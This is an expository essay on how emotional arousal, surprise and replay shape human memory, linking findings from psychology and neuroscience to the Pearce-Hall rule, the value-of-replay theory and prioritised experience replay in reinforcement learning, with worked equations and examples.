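In a 1971 experiment, people studied line drawings of everyday objects with one emotional picture in the middle, a model from a "sun tanning" magazine. They recalled this picture extremely well but recalled the drawings near it less well. Later experiments found that an unusual neutral picture was also easy to recall, but it impaired recall of the pictures near it less than an emotional one did.

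The retrieved-context model did not at first reproduce good recall of a lone emotional item in a list. It recalled the item only 29% of the time, compared with 66% for a neutral item in the same place, because the emotional item had so little in common with the rest of the list. Talmi and colleagues had to triple the usual strength of the item's emotional links to produce good recall. To reproduce the harm to memory for neighbouring items, they also assumed that a lone emotional item causes a sharper break in the temporal context.

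With these changes, after recalling the emotional item, the model is less likely to move on to the one that followed it. People tend to recall lists in this forward order. In *Emotional salience modulates the forward-flow of memory*, Peris-Yague, Frank and colleagues (2024) found that emotional salience changes this tendency. They tested 70 people on word lists that contained either an emotional word or one that looked different from the rest.

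A person's goals also affect how arousal changes memory for neighbouring items. In three studies published in 2014, Sakaki, Fryer and Mather showed people a neutral item followed by an arousing or neutral image. The arousing image improved memory for the preceding item when people had prioritised it, and impaired it when they had not. Positive and negative images both had this effect.

This is the best evidence for arousal-biased competition, because arousal helped or harmed memory for the same kind of item, depending on the item's priority. The other accounts don't predict this reversal. If arousal strengthened everything a person had just experienced, it should have improved memory in both conditions. If an emotional image merely broke up the context, it should have made the preceding item harder to recall in both.

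In two experiments, *The Effects of Goal Relevance and Perceptual Features on Emotional Items* found that emotion's effect on memory for an item's neutral background depended on both the item's visual features and its relevance to the person's goal.

### Can a later event rescue an earlier memory?

In Sakaki, Fryer and Mather's experiments, the arousing image came straight after the item it affected. The modulation account allows arousal to work over longer intervals, and the tag-and-capture theory explains how this could happen at synapses. A weak experience leaves a chemical tag at the synapses it activated. The tag normally fades within a few hours. If something important happens before then, neurons make proteins that the tagged synapses can capture, and a memory that would have faded becomes lasting. The theory comes from recordings of long-term potentiation, and later experiments showed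 that exploring a new place could make weak memories last in animals.

Mather and colleagues' biological version of arousal-biased competition, called GANE ("glutamate amplifies noradrenergic effects"), works much faster than tagging and capture. Glutamate is the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another, so there is more of it where the brain is processing something. In this theory, noradrenaline strengthens processing where glutamate is already high. Ritchey, Murty and Dunsmoor (2016), in *Adaptive memory systems for remembering the salient and the seemingly mundane*, point out that GANE requires both chemicals to be present at the same time, whereas a tag and the proteins it captures can arrive minutes or hours apart.

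Dunsmoor and Murty, in *How our emotions transform mundane events into strong memories*, give the example of someone who learns that a friend has fallen ill and then remembers details of the lunch they shared last Wednesday. It would be useful if the bad news strengthened memory of the lunch but not of everything else that happened that day.

Dunsmoor, Murty, Davachi and Phelps tested this in 2015. People first sorted pictures of animals and tools, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw new animals and tools, and received mild electric shocks with many of the pictures from one category. If the shocks came with animals, people later recognised more animals than tools from the first stage, although that stage had involved no shocks. The benefit appeared only after a delay, and not for pictures that people had seen repeatedly at the start. This fits the idea that a later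 event strengthens weak memories during consolidation. Scientific American's *New Experiences Can Strengthen Old Memories* reported that scientists had not previously been able to reproduce this finding from animal research in people.

Kalbe and Schwabe then ran four similar studies with 285 people in total. The fourth was a preregistered direct replication of the 2015 experiment. People recognised pictures from the shocked category better if they had seen them during the shocks, so the procedure had affected memory. But as a group, they showed no reliable benefit for pictures they had seen before the shocks.

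In *Is there selective retroactive memory enhancement in humans?*, Koevoet and Postma (2023) combined these studies with others that used shocks, rewards or similar events. Across 14 experiments and 637 people, the average effect was 0.16 standard deviations. Small experiments tended to report larger effects, which suggests that small experiments with null results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.02, with a range from 0 to 0.19. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is moderate evidence against the effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

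The experiments may also have been poorly suited to detecting the effect. Tag-and-capture should rescue weak memories, but in 11 of the 14 experiments people decided whether each picture showed an animal or a tool. This required thinking about what the picture meant, which usually produces a fairly strong memory. However, the original experiment found the benefit with the same task, so the task alone can't explain the difference.

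### Did the average hide two kinds of people?

An average near zero could conceal people who respond in different ways. Baczkowski, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent modes of episodic organization underlie whether emotional learning enhances memory*, looked for such differences in the data from Kalbe and Schwabe's 285 participants. They used a model that separates memory from guessing:

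*P*("old") = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*γ*

For a picture that someone has seen before, *ρ* is the probability that they recognise it and *γ* is the probability that they guess "old" if they don't. If both are 0.5, the person will call 75% of the old pictures "old" but recognise only 50% of them.

A version of the model with two groups predicted the responses of people left out of the fitting better than a version with one. The groups were of roughly similar size, and had these estimated chances of recognising a picture:

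| When people saw the picture | Group 1, unshocked category | Group 1, shocked category | Group 2, unshocked category | Group 2, shocked category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shocks | 48% | 51% | 55% | 55% |
| During the shocks | 54% | 74% | 40% | 50% |
| After the shocks | 33% | 41% | 42% | 44% |

In Group 1, the benefit was large for pictures seen during the period of the shocks and carried over to pictures from the same category seen afterwards. In Group 2, it was smaller and mostly limited to the period of the shocks. Neither group showed a clear benefit for pictures seen beforehand. The odds of recognising an earlier picture from the shocked category were 1.11 times those for the other category in Group 1 and 1.01 times in Group 2, and both figures are compatible with no difference. Comparing the two groups therefore can't explain why the 2015 experiment found a backward effect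 and the later studies did not.

Baczkowski and colleagues suggest that Group 1 organised their memories around what mattered emotionally, while Group 2 organised them around when things happened. They infer this from recognition scores, as the experiments did not measure how people divided the session into separate events. The groups had similar skin conductance responses and learned equally well which category predicted shocks, so stronger arousal doesn't seem to explain the difference. The same two patterns appeared in all four studies, but they found them in data collected for another purpose. A new experiment would need to show that a person who fits one pattern will do so again.

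The forward effect is also easier to explain than the backward one. After the shocks, people may have paid closer attention to the category paired with shocks, or the emotional context may have lingered. Stress hormones could also have remained high, as the modulation account would suggest. Better memory for later pictures is therefore weak evidence for any one account.

### Graded rescue

Lin, Reinhart and colleagues reported a backward effect in *Salient experiences enhance mundane memories through graded prioritization* (*Science Advances*, 2025). According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Emotional Events Rescue Weak Memories, Making Them Last Longer*, they ran ten studies with 648 participants, slightly more than in all the experiments Koevoet and Postma pooled. They found that an important event improved weak memories of things people had seen before it, as well as things they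 saw after it.

Science News' *Striking moments make previous memories stronger* describes an experiment with more than 100 people. Participants viewed pictures of animals and tools, then earned points for labelling new ones. Some might get 900 points for an animal and 1 for a tool, and others the reverse. The next day, participants who had earned large rewards for animals remembered about 50% of the animals from the first stage, compared with about 45% for those who had earned small rewards. Large rewards for tools did not improve memory for earlier tools. Lin suspects that people already remembered the tools too well to benefit. This fits tag-and-capture, but a stronger test would weaken memory for the tools and check whether large rewards then improve it.

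Earlier pictures benefited more if they were more similar to the rewarded ones, as measured by a neural network trained on images. How well people learned about the rewards predicted the benefit for later pictures but not for earlier ones. The benefit for earlier pictures therefore did not simply grow with the importance of the event.

Graded rescue might partly reconcile the conflicting results. If memory improves only for the earlier animals most similar to the later ones, averaging over all the earlier animals could hide the effect. Researchers could check this by applying the same similarity measure to Kalbe and Schwabe's data. Rewards may also work differently from shocks, but other evidence on rewards is mixed. *Reward conditioning may not have an effect on category-specific memory* followed up an earlier experiment in which rewards strengthened memory for related pictures, and its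 title casts doubt on that result.

*Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* reports that a later experience strengthened earlier memories. In counterconditioning, something that used to come with a threat now comes with a reward. This strengthened people's memory for pictures from the earlier threat stage more than stopping the threat did. But those pictures already belonged to a threatening category when people first saw them, so the result is weaker evidence about whether later emotion can strengthen a neutral memory.

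Even a reliable backward effect might not come from tag-and-capture. A hamster in the second stage could remind someone of a hamster in the first, and recalling the earlier picture would be extra practice at remembering it. *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* describes evidence that related material helps memory in this way, without the need for arousal. Reminding would also explain why similar pictures benefit most. Reminding alone can't explain the effect of reward size, since people with large and small rewards saw the same kinds of picture. But a large reward might make people look harder at the new hamster and so be reminded of the old one more often.

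The timing of the benefit partly tests these explanations. In two experiments, *Prioritizing Detailed Item Memories Through Post-Encoding Motivation Requires Consolidation* found that giving people a reason to remember items improved immediate memory if it came before learning, but not if it came afterwards. Any benefit from motivation after learning required time for consolidation. A storage account predicts this, but practice at recalling something can also help more on a later test than on an immediate one.

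### Which accounts can hold together

The failed replications tested whether emotion selectively strengthens earlier memories from a related category. They don't contradict the evidence that arousal after learning can strengthen recent memories in general. Koevoet and Postma note that studies of animals and people have found this general benefit, for example from stress or a new experience shortly after learning. Strengthening all recent memories might be safer than selecting by category, because an animal that has just escaped a predator can't be sure which details will help it avoid the next one.

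General strengthening is too slow to explain why people remember an emotional picture better than a neutral one they saw a few seconds later. Either arousal also has a fast, selective effect, or the difference comes from attention or retrieval. GANE is one proposed mechanism for such a fast effect. In the stimulation experiments, one second of amygdala stimulation improved memory for particular objects, although some patients showed no benefit. This suggests that the brain can strengthen memories selectively.

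Those stimulation experiments and the drug experiments in rats are the strongest evidence that arousal affects storage, because the treatment came after learning. The tests also didn't use free recall, where emotional items can crowd out neutral ones. The retrieved-context model doesn't include consolidation, so it can't explain these results as it stands. Talmi and colleagues say consolidation is outside the scope of their model, but they don't deny that it contributes.

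The list-composition effect is equally hard to explain by consolidation alone, because it appears within minutes and because the type of list changes recall even when people seem to attend to emotional pictures equally across list types. Explaining it probably requires some competition at retrieval. Of the three accounts, only arousal-biased competition explains why the same arousing image can improve memory for one preceding item and impair it for another.

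The three accounts can therefore all be partly right. Arousal may bias attention during an event, strengthen storage over the following hours, and help emotional memories compete at recall. The accounts differ mainly in how much they think each process contributes to people's usually better memory for emotional events, especially after a delay.

Testing people a day or more after they see a list of only emotional or only neutral pictures would help to separate storage from retrieval. If arousal strengthens consolidation, people should forget the emotional list more slowly, provided the pictures in each list are equally related in meaning. If the emotional advantage depends mainly on competition at recall, it should stay small even after the delay, because the emotional pictures don't compete with neutral ones.

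## When should any learner weight some experiences more than others?

Arousal may bring an event more attention, firmer storage and easier recall, but we can't infer from this that the event was worth the extra weight. Giving one experience more weight usually leaves less for others, so it helps only if that experience will matter more later. Theorists have tried to work out when it will, in terms that apply equally to rats, people and programs with replay buffers. Most of their proposals concern what to store or replay, but Talmi and colleagues point out that a full account must also cover which associations to form and which memories to retrieve later.

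### Affect and prediction error

Emotional events are often surprising, so surprise could partly explain why people remember them better. Rouhani, Niv and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple routes to enhanced memory for emotionally relevant events*, distinguish two routes to better memory. In the affect route, arousal or the pursuit of a reward strengthens memory, largely through noradrenaline and dopamine. In the prediction-error route, memory improves when an outcome differs from what the person expected.

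Their example is a taxpayer who expects a $1,000 refund but owes $1,000, which is both an unpleasant outcome and a prediction error of −$2,000. A neighbour who correctly expected to owe $1,000 has the same outcome but no prediction error.

Kalbe and Schwabe used electric shocks to separate the effects of arousal and prediction error (surprise at an outcome) on memory. People saw a new picture on each trial and predicted whether a shock would follow. They later recognised a picture better if the outcome had surprised them, whether they received an unexpected shock or expected one that didn't come. Neither the shock itself nor the expectation of it explained this. Stronger arousal at the outcome also went with better memory, but arousal and prediction error together predicted recognition better than either did alone.

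In another experiment that Rouhani and colleagues review, researchers told participants beforehand about a stressful event. Participants still had the normal physical stress response, but most of the usual memory benefit disappeared. This is hard to explain if arousal alone is enough to strengthen memory. However, forewarned participants may have paid less attention, so the result doesn't show that prediction error acts directly on storage. Prediction errors also improve memory on tests given straight after learning as well as a day later, which suggests an effect on encoding.

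The sign of a reward prediction error matters when a cue announces the reward, but not when the reward arrives. Rouhani and Niv showed people one image with the cue and another with the reward. People remembered the first image better when the cue predicted more reward than the alternative would have. They remembered the second better when the reward was surprisingly large or small, so a single surprise score for the whole episode would not capture both effects.

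### The Pearce-Hall rule

Remembering an event is also different from learning from it. In the reward experiments, surprising outcomes made people revise their reward estimates more and remember the events better, but the two effects were uncorrelated. When rewards varied widely, people revised their estimates more cautiously than when rewards were steady, yet remembered more of what they had seen. Brains may therefore set how much an event affects learning separately from how well it is remembered, as an engineer can in an AI system.

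The Pearce-Hall rule, which takes its name from two psychologists, concerns the weight a learner gives to new evidence about a cue. A common modern version has two steps:

*V* ← *V* + *αδ*

*α* ← (1 − *η*)*α* + *η*|*δ*|

*V* is the outcome the learner expects after the cue, *δ* is the signed prediction error and |*δ*| is its size. The cue has its own learning rate, *α*, which rises after large errors of either sign, and *η* sets how quickly it rises. Suppose a tone has long meant nothing, so that *V* is 0 and *α* has fallen to 0.1, and let *η* be 0.5. A shock of size 1 then follows the tone. The learner's expectation rises by only 0.1, but *α* jumps to 0.55. A second shock raises the expectation by 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.5. The surprise of the first shock makes the learner learn more from the second, but it gives no extra weight to the first, which a person would probably remember best.

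Some evidence links the amygdala to this changing learning rate. In 2011, Li, Schiller and colleagues scanned people's brains during a task in which cues swapped whether they predicted an electric shock. Activity in the amygdala correlated with *α*, while activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, correlated with the signed error. In 2010, Roesch and colleagues reported that neurons in rats' basolateral amygdala fired more when rewards were better or worse than expected.

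The amygdala may instead respond to how certain a person is. *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* found that amygdala activity best matched the precision, or certainty, of a model that included knowledge of when cues were likely to swap meanings. This measure was almost uncorrelated with the Pearce-Hall learning rate, so the two accounts describe different signals. However, the studies behind them used different tasks, and the amygdala contains many kinds of neuron, so both accounts could be partly right.

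Whether a learner should follow the Pearce-Hall rule depends on why it was surprised. For a learner that tracks a single quantity, with bell-shaped uncertainty and noise, the best learning rate is

*k* = *U* / (*U* + *N*)

where *U* is the variance of its uncertainty about the true value and *N* is the variance of the random noise in each outcome. If both are 1, the learner should move halfway towards each new outcome. If *N* is 9, it should move only a tenth of the way, even though its errors will be much larger. The Pearce-Hall rule would raise the learning rate in both cases. It is a good rule when large errors mean that the world has changed, since a change makes old estimates uncertain, and a bad one when they come from noise. The people who learned more slowly from widely varying rewards behaved as this formula recommends.

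A rival rule, from the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, gives more attention to cues that have predicted outcomes reliably. A learner can sensibly follow both rules, despite their apparent contradiction, by attending to the most informative cue when it appears and learning more when that cue proves wrong. A model that let both signals change the learning rate fitted the data from Rouhani and Niv's participants better than a model with either signal alone.

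### Drawing disasters more often

Rare disasters are a problem for a learner that can consult only a few experiences. Suppose a journey costs a driver 1 point of trouble with probability 0.99 and 1,000 points with probability 0.01. The average cost is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

A driver who judges the road from ten randomly drawn journeys has a 90% chance of drawing no disaster, and will then conclude that the average is 1. The driver would need about 8,000 journeys to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the true average.

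Statisticians handle this with importance sampling, which draws important outcomes more often than they naturally occur, then reduces their weight to compensate. If an outcome has probability *p* and the learner draws it with probability *q*, its importance weight is *p*/*q*. A learner that draws outcomes in proportion to probability times loss will draw the disaster with probability 10/10.99, or about 91% of the time. The disaster's weight is then 0.01099 and the ordinary journey's is 10.99. A single draw of either kind therefore gives the exact expected loss, since 1,000 × 0.01099 and 1 × 10.99 both equal 10.99.

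Without the weights, the average would be about 910. The true average already accounts for the size of the disaster, so drawing disasters more often because they are large, and then taking an unweighted average, counts their size twice.

The learner can't calculate the exact weights without knowing the average it is trying to find. A common remedy is to use weights that are correct only relative to one another, and to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights. The best choice of *q* is then roughly proportional to an outcome's probability times its distance from the average, and a rough guess of the average is enough. In the example, this means drawing the disaster half the time. With ten draws, about two thirds of the estimates fall between 7.7 and 15.9. The average estimate is 14.7, which is too high by about a third, but most estimates are far closer to the truth than 1 is.

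Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, use this idea to explain why people overestimate the frequency of terrorism and other extreme events that come easily to mind. In their model, people make decisions by imagining a few possible outcomes, and are more likely to imagine extreme ones. This biases their judgments, but when they have so little time to think, some bias is reasonable if it keeps them from overlooking the outcomes that matter most. *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) gives the example that 38% of Americans said the attacks of September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas.

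The argument justifies bringing extreme events to mind often, provided the learner then discounts them rather than treating the resulting sample as typical. If arousal makes a person store or recall more disasters, and they later judge risk by how many come to mind, their estimate will be closer to 910 than to 10.99. A machine can avoid this error more easily because it can record how often its replay rule drew each experience. Prioritised experience replay uses importance weights to make this correction. A person has no such record and must rely on general knowledge that disasters are rarer than they seem.

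### The value of replaying a memory

An accurate estimate is useful for decisions only if it could change what the learner does. Mattar and Daw built a theory of replay on this idea in 2018. According to *Exploring replay*, they treated each replay as a small calculation that updates the value of one action in one place, and asked how much extra reward the update would bring.

Imagine a rat in a maze. Let *V*ₒ(*s*) be the total future reward it can expect from place *s* if it keeps making its old choices, and *V*ₙ(*s*) the total if it makes the new choices that follow from a replay. Reward *i* steps away counts for *γ*^*i* as much as reward now. The benefit of the new choices is then

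*V*ₙ(*s*) − *V*ₒ(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *γ* × (average benefit at the next place)

Here *g*(*s*) is the improvement from choosing differently at *s* itself. The average is over the places the rat would reach next by its old choices. The benefit at the next place can be expanded in the same way, and so on for every later step. But replaying one memory changes the rat's choices at only one place, *k*, so *g* is zero everywhere else. All that remains is *g*(*k*), counted once for each expected visit to *k*:

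value of replay = gain × need

gain = *g*(*k*)

need = *P*₀ + *γP*₁ + *γ*²*P*₂ + …

*P*ᵢ is the probability that the rat will be at *k* after *i* steps. Gain is how much better the rat's choice at *k* will be, and need is how often it will visit *k*, with visits that come sooner counting for more.

Suppose *k* is a junction where the rat believes the left passage is worth 2 food pellets and the right passage 1. It always takes the passage it thinks is better. The rat is two steps from the junction and will pass it once, so with *γ* at 0.9 the need is 0.9² = 0.81. Each row below shows a separate discovery the rat could replay, with shocks counted as lost pellets.

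| What the rat discovers | Prediction error | Gain | Value of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right passage is worth 6 | +5 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3.24 |
| The left passage is worth 7 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| The left passage is worth −3 | −5 | 1 − (−3) = 4 | 3.24 |
| The right passage is worth −4 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

All four discoveries have an unsigned prediction error of 5, but only two would change the rat's choice. The sign of the error doesn't identify those two either, since one is better than expected and the other worse. If an experimenter is about to move the rat to another maze permanently, the need is zero, and none of the four is worth replaying for this purpose.

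A rat that sometimes chooses at random would gain a little from learning that its favourite passage is even better than it expected, because it would then take that passage more often. The calculation also scores one replay at a time, so it misses memories that are useless alone but make a later replay valuable.

The theory explains several patterns in rats' replay. After an unexpected reward, it is useful to update the place just before it, then the place before that, so replay should run backwards from the reward. Before a journey, need is highest for the places ahead, so replay should run forwards. Recordings from the hippocampus show both patterns. Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster found that rats produced more backward replay when a reward grew and less when it disappeared, while forward replay hardly changed. Unsigned prediction error alone can't explain this, since both changes were surprising.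 The theory explains the difference by the small gain from replaying a lost reward on a track with nowhere better to go, where the loss doesn't change what the rat should do.

The evidence in people is less direct. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, signs of replay in brain scans during rest correlated with how much people later changed their choices after the rewards had changed. The researchers used the brain's response to unsigned prediction error (the size of a surprise, whether good or bad) to indicate which experiences people would replay. They note that whether a surprise should change a choice depends on what the replayed experiences contain.

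Replay may also help protect memories that would otherwise fade, a purpose that gain and need leave out. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, as the theory would suggest. After learning the result, with no choice immediately ahead, they replayed paths more if they had visited them less often in the recent past. A program with an intact replay buffer doesn't need to protect the stored records, but its neural network may still forget what it learned from them.

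### Where arousal can stand in for gain and need

To know how much it would gain from replaying an experience, a learner must know how the replay will change its choices, which normally requires doing the replay first. Mattar and Daw acknowledged that a real brain would need an approximation that takes less computation. Arousal is one candidate because it is available during the event, long before the learner knows what the event will be useful for.

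Arousal would work well as a signal to give more weight to a near-miss at a junction that a driver passes every morning. The near-miss is arousing, and the driver can brake earlier next time and will be back at the junction tomorrow. Arousal could also track need when it comes from a current state such as hunger or fear, since a hungry animal will probably soon have to choose where to look for food.

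Arousal is a poor guide when the stakes are high but there is nothing to decide. An earthquake on a holiday abroad may be terrifying, but its need is low for someone who will never go back. If a patient must have an operation they dread, going over it again won't improve the decision to have it. By contrast, a notice that a driver's usual exit will be closed for a month causes little arousal but improves a choice every working day. Arousal also roughly measures how much is at stake, whereas gain measures how much better one action is than another. If every route out of a burning building is equally dangerous, the stakes are enormous but the gain from choosing between the routes is zero.

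Arousal is a better guide to which memories a learner should keep than to which it should go on replaying. Losing a useful memory is usually a bigger mistake than keeping a useless one, and by the time the learner replays its memories, it often knows more about the choices it will face.

### Consolidating only what generalises

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that the brain should transfer a memory from the hippocampus to the cortex only as far as this improves predictions about new situations. Under this rule, a frightening event would get no special treatment unless it also revealed something predictable.

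They illustrate the idea with three simple neural networks. The "teacher" represents the environment and generates examples, each with a set of inputs and an output. Part of each output follows a fixed rule and the rest is noise. The "notebook", which represents the hippocampus, stores each example after one exposure. The "student", which represents the cortex, learns gradually as the notebook replays those examples.

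In the main simulations, the notebook stored 100 examples with 100 inputs each and replayed them repeatedly. Without noise, the student's predictions for new examples kept improving. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, they improved at first and then got worse because the student had begun to overfit, learning the noise in the stored examples as well as the rule. When the signal was only a twentieth as strong as the noise, even a little replay could make the predictions worse.

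The best learning rate, *k*, shows why in a simpler case. A learner that has seen one example should move 80% of the way towards fitting it if *U* is four times *N*, but only about 5% of the way if *U* is a twentieth of *N*. Repeated replay pushes the learner towards 100% in both cases.

Sun and colleagues propose that consolidation should stop when further consolidation would make predictions worse. A program can find this point by holding back some stored examples and stopping when its predictions for them get worse. The researchers doubt that the brain does this, because it would have to set aside some memories and never learn from them. It might instead use a rough sign of predictability, such as how quickly it learns at first.

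In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. She sees birds catching fish and tastes fresh strawberries, and her father's shirt happens to match the strawberries. Her cortex should learn that birds catch fish and that strawberries are sweet. The matching colours predict nothing, so they should stay only in her hippocampus's record of the day. Similarly, the brain should consolidate a rare fact from a wise source more than frequently repeated misinformation.

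This need not conflict with the amygdala's role. Quanta Magazine's *The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It* points out that exceptional experiences can be vital to remember, even if they don't fit a general rule. Arousal might help the hippocampus keep such an event in detail, while predictability determines how much the cortex learns from it. This would fit the evidence that noradrenaline after training keeps rats' memories specific and dependent on the hippocampus. Rouhani and colleagues describe a similar result in people, where a drug that raised noradrenaline after learning made the hippocampus more involved in memory 28 days later.

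The theory has two important gaps. Sun and colleagues call its match with past experiments inconclusive, because nobody yet knows how to measure predictability in most of those experiments or in ordinary life. They also measure success by the average squared error over possible future experiences, which ignores how much each error harms the learner. Mistaking a snake for a stick could count as no worse than mistaking a stick for a snake. If some errors can kill, an animal may do well to learn a weak pattern from one terrible event, even if this leads to many false alarms.

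### When priority stays too high

Intrusive memories show the harm that false alarms can do. They come to mind without any attempt to recall them, and are a core symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They also occur in depression, social anxiety and several other disorders. *Multiple memory systems, multiple time points* notes that involuntary recall can be useful, and that lasting memories of bad experiences can help people deal with similar situations. Recall becomes disabling when it is distressing and unwanted and disrupts what the person is doing.

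According to Kobelt, Waldhauser and Axmacher (2024), intrusive memories contain distinct sensory and emotional details but are poorly integrated into conceptual memory. Many cues that merely look or sound similar can trigger them. A learner with such memories recalls them in many situations where they don't apply, without the knowledge that would show why they don't. Researchers disagree about how fragmented traumatic memories are. Rubin and colleagues (2016) compared accounts given by people with and without PTSD and found no difference in coherence.

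*A Memory-Based Theory of Emotional Disorders* adapts the retrieved-context model to explain how mood and memory can sustain each other. Recalling a distressing event restores the emotional state that went with it, which can then cue more distressing memories.

Such a loop could make a traumatic memory increasingly dominant even when nothing new has happened to justify it. Suppose a person has 100 ordinary memories of strength 1 and one traumatic memory of strength 50, and that each comes to mind in proportion to its strength. The trauma then accounts for a third of all recall. If every recall adds 1 to the strength of that memory, the trauma's expected share stays at a third. But if recalling the trauma arouses the person again and adds 5, its share reaches about half after some 33 recollections in total, and keeps growing. The event may be one that can't recur, which makes the need close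 to zero, or one that the person couldn't have prevented, which makes the gain close to zero.

Prediction error is less prone to this problem because it shrinks as the learner comes to expect the outcome. It persists if outcomes are noisy. But recalling an event doesn't by itself make it more surprising, whereas arousal can return in full each time a person remembers it.

Rouhani and colleagues link the affect route to better memory with drugs that reduce the effects of noradrenaline or stress hormones, and the prediction-error route with therapies that change what patients expect. In exposure therapy, for example, patients face what they fear and find that the expected harm doesn't happen. Treatment tends to work better when this strongly contradicts their expectations. Rouhani and colleagues also suggest telling soldiers and emergency crews in detail beforehand what might happen, so that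 a terrible event is less surprising.

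## How does prioritised experience replay work, and does it beat random replay?

Prioritised experience replay uses the size of an experience's last prediction error as an easily computed substitute for the true value of replaying it. In 2015 the method made programs much better at Atari video games, and it still helps on some tasks where success is rare. In most of the wider comparisons since then, it has done about as well as uniform replay. Random noise in the rewards can make it perform far worse.

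### From prioritised sweeping to replay

The idea comes from prioritised sweeping, a planning method that Moore and Atkeson published in 1993. It suits a program with a model that predicts which situation follows from each action. Suppose such a program discovers a reward in a maze of 1,000 squares. At first, only the squares next to the reward need a new value. Updating squares in random order would waste most of the early updates, because any other square's value can't change until a neighbour's has. Prioritised sweeping updates the square whose value would change most, so higher values spread backwards along the paths that lead to the reward.

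Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) applied this idea in *Prioritized Experience Replay* to programs that have no model and learn only from stored experiences. They measured the possible gain on an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk, in which the program passes through a row of situations, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the run, and the only reward is at the far end. With ten situations, a program that acts at random succeeds about once in 1,024 runs, so its buffer holds very few successes.

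On this task, they compared uniform replay with an "oracle" that always picked the experience whose replay would most reduce the program's total error. The oracle's advantage grew exponentially with the length of the row. No practical program could use the oracle, because doing so requires knowing the result of each update beforehand. But replaying the experience with the largest known prediction error also saved a large share of the learning steps.

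Always replaying the experience with the largest error has drawbacks. The program recalculates an experience's error only when it replays that experience, so it may never return to one that began with a small error. A noisy reward can keep the same experience at the top of the list. The network may also overfit the few experiences it replays repeatedly. Schaul and colleagues therefore drew experiences at random, but with unequal probabilities.

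### The algorithm

Each stored experience *i* has a priority

*p*ᵢ = |*δ*ᵢ| + *ε*

where *δ*ᵢ is its last known prediction error. The small number *ε* ensures that the program can still draw an experience whose error is zero. With *N* experiences in the buffer, the probability of drawing experience *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^*α* / (*p*₁^*α* + *p*₂^*α* + … + *p*ₙ^*α*)

with *n* = *N* in the last term. The exponent *α* sets how much priority matters. At 0 the rule becomes uniform replay, and at 1 the probability is proportional to the priority.

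The program then multiplies its learning step by an importance weight:

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* × *P*(*i*)))^*β*

The exponent *β* sets how much the weights correct for unequal sampling, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. To keep learning stable, the program also divides the weights by the largest one, so they can only make updates smaller.

A new experience has no known error, so the program gives it the highest priority any experience has had so far. After replaying a batch, the program calculates new errors and updates priorities only for the experiences in that batch.

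Suppose a buffer holds four experiences with priorities 1, 1, 2 and 4, and both exponents are 1. The priorities add up to 8.

| Experience | Priority | Probability | Weight | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The program draws D four times as often as A, but each step on D counts for a quarter as much. If *g* is the step that each experience would cause without a weight, the average step with the unscaled weights is

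0.125 × 2*g*(A) + 0.125 × 2*g*(B) + 0.25 × 1*g*(C) + 0.5 × 0.5*g*(D)

Each probability times its weight is 0.25, so this is the plain average of the four steps, as in uniform replay. The same holds for any buffer, because full correction makes *P*(*i*) × *w*ᵢ equal to 1/*N*. Scaling the weights halves the average step in this example but doesn't change its direction.

This assumes the program divides by the same number each time. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, point out that dividing by the largest weight in each batch, as their own program does, changes the average. In the extreme case of a batch with a single experience, the weight is always 1, so the correction disappears.

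Prioritising can help even with full correction, because it makes the steps vary less. Suppose the four experiences all push one parameter in the same direction, by amounts equal to their priorities. Uniform replay then takes steps of 1, 1, 2 or 4, which average 2. Prioritised replay multiplies these steps by correction weights of 2, 2, 1 and 0.5, so every step is 2. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove a general version of this result. Among sampling schemes with the same average step, the one with the least variance draws experiences in proportion to the size of their steps, then scales all the steps to the same size. In a real network, experiences push many parameters in different directions and the priorities are partly out of date, so the benefit is often much smaller.

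Schaul and colleagues raised *β* gradually during training, from 0.4 to 1 in the version described here, so the correction was only partial for most of training. They argued that a small bias matters little while the program's behaviour and predictions are still changing quickly. They set *α* to 0.6, which would reduce D's probability from 50% to about 40%. They also tried a version that bases priority on the rank of an experience's error, so the largest error gets the same priority however far it exceeds the next largest.

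### The original Atari result

The main test added prioritised replay to the deep Q-network, a program that learns to play Atari games from the screen image. The program kept its last million experiences and trained on a batch of 32 of these after every four new ones, so it replayed each experience eight times on average.

With prioritised replay, scores improved substantially on 41 of 49 games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score, the median rose from 48% to 106%. When Schaul and colleagues also added it to a stronger program, Double DQN, the median across 57 games rose from 111% to 128%, and the program learned about twice as fast. Fujimoto and colleagues cite a later study that compared several improvements to deep Q-learning and found that prioritised replay was the most important.

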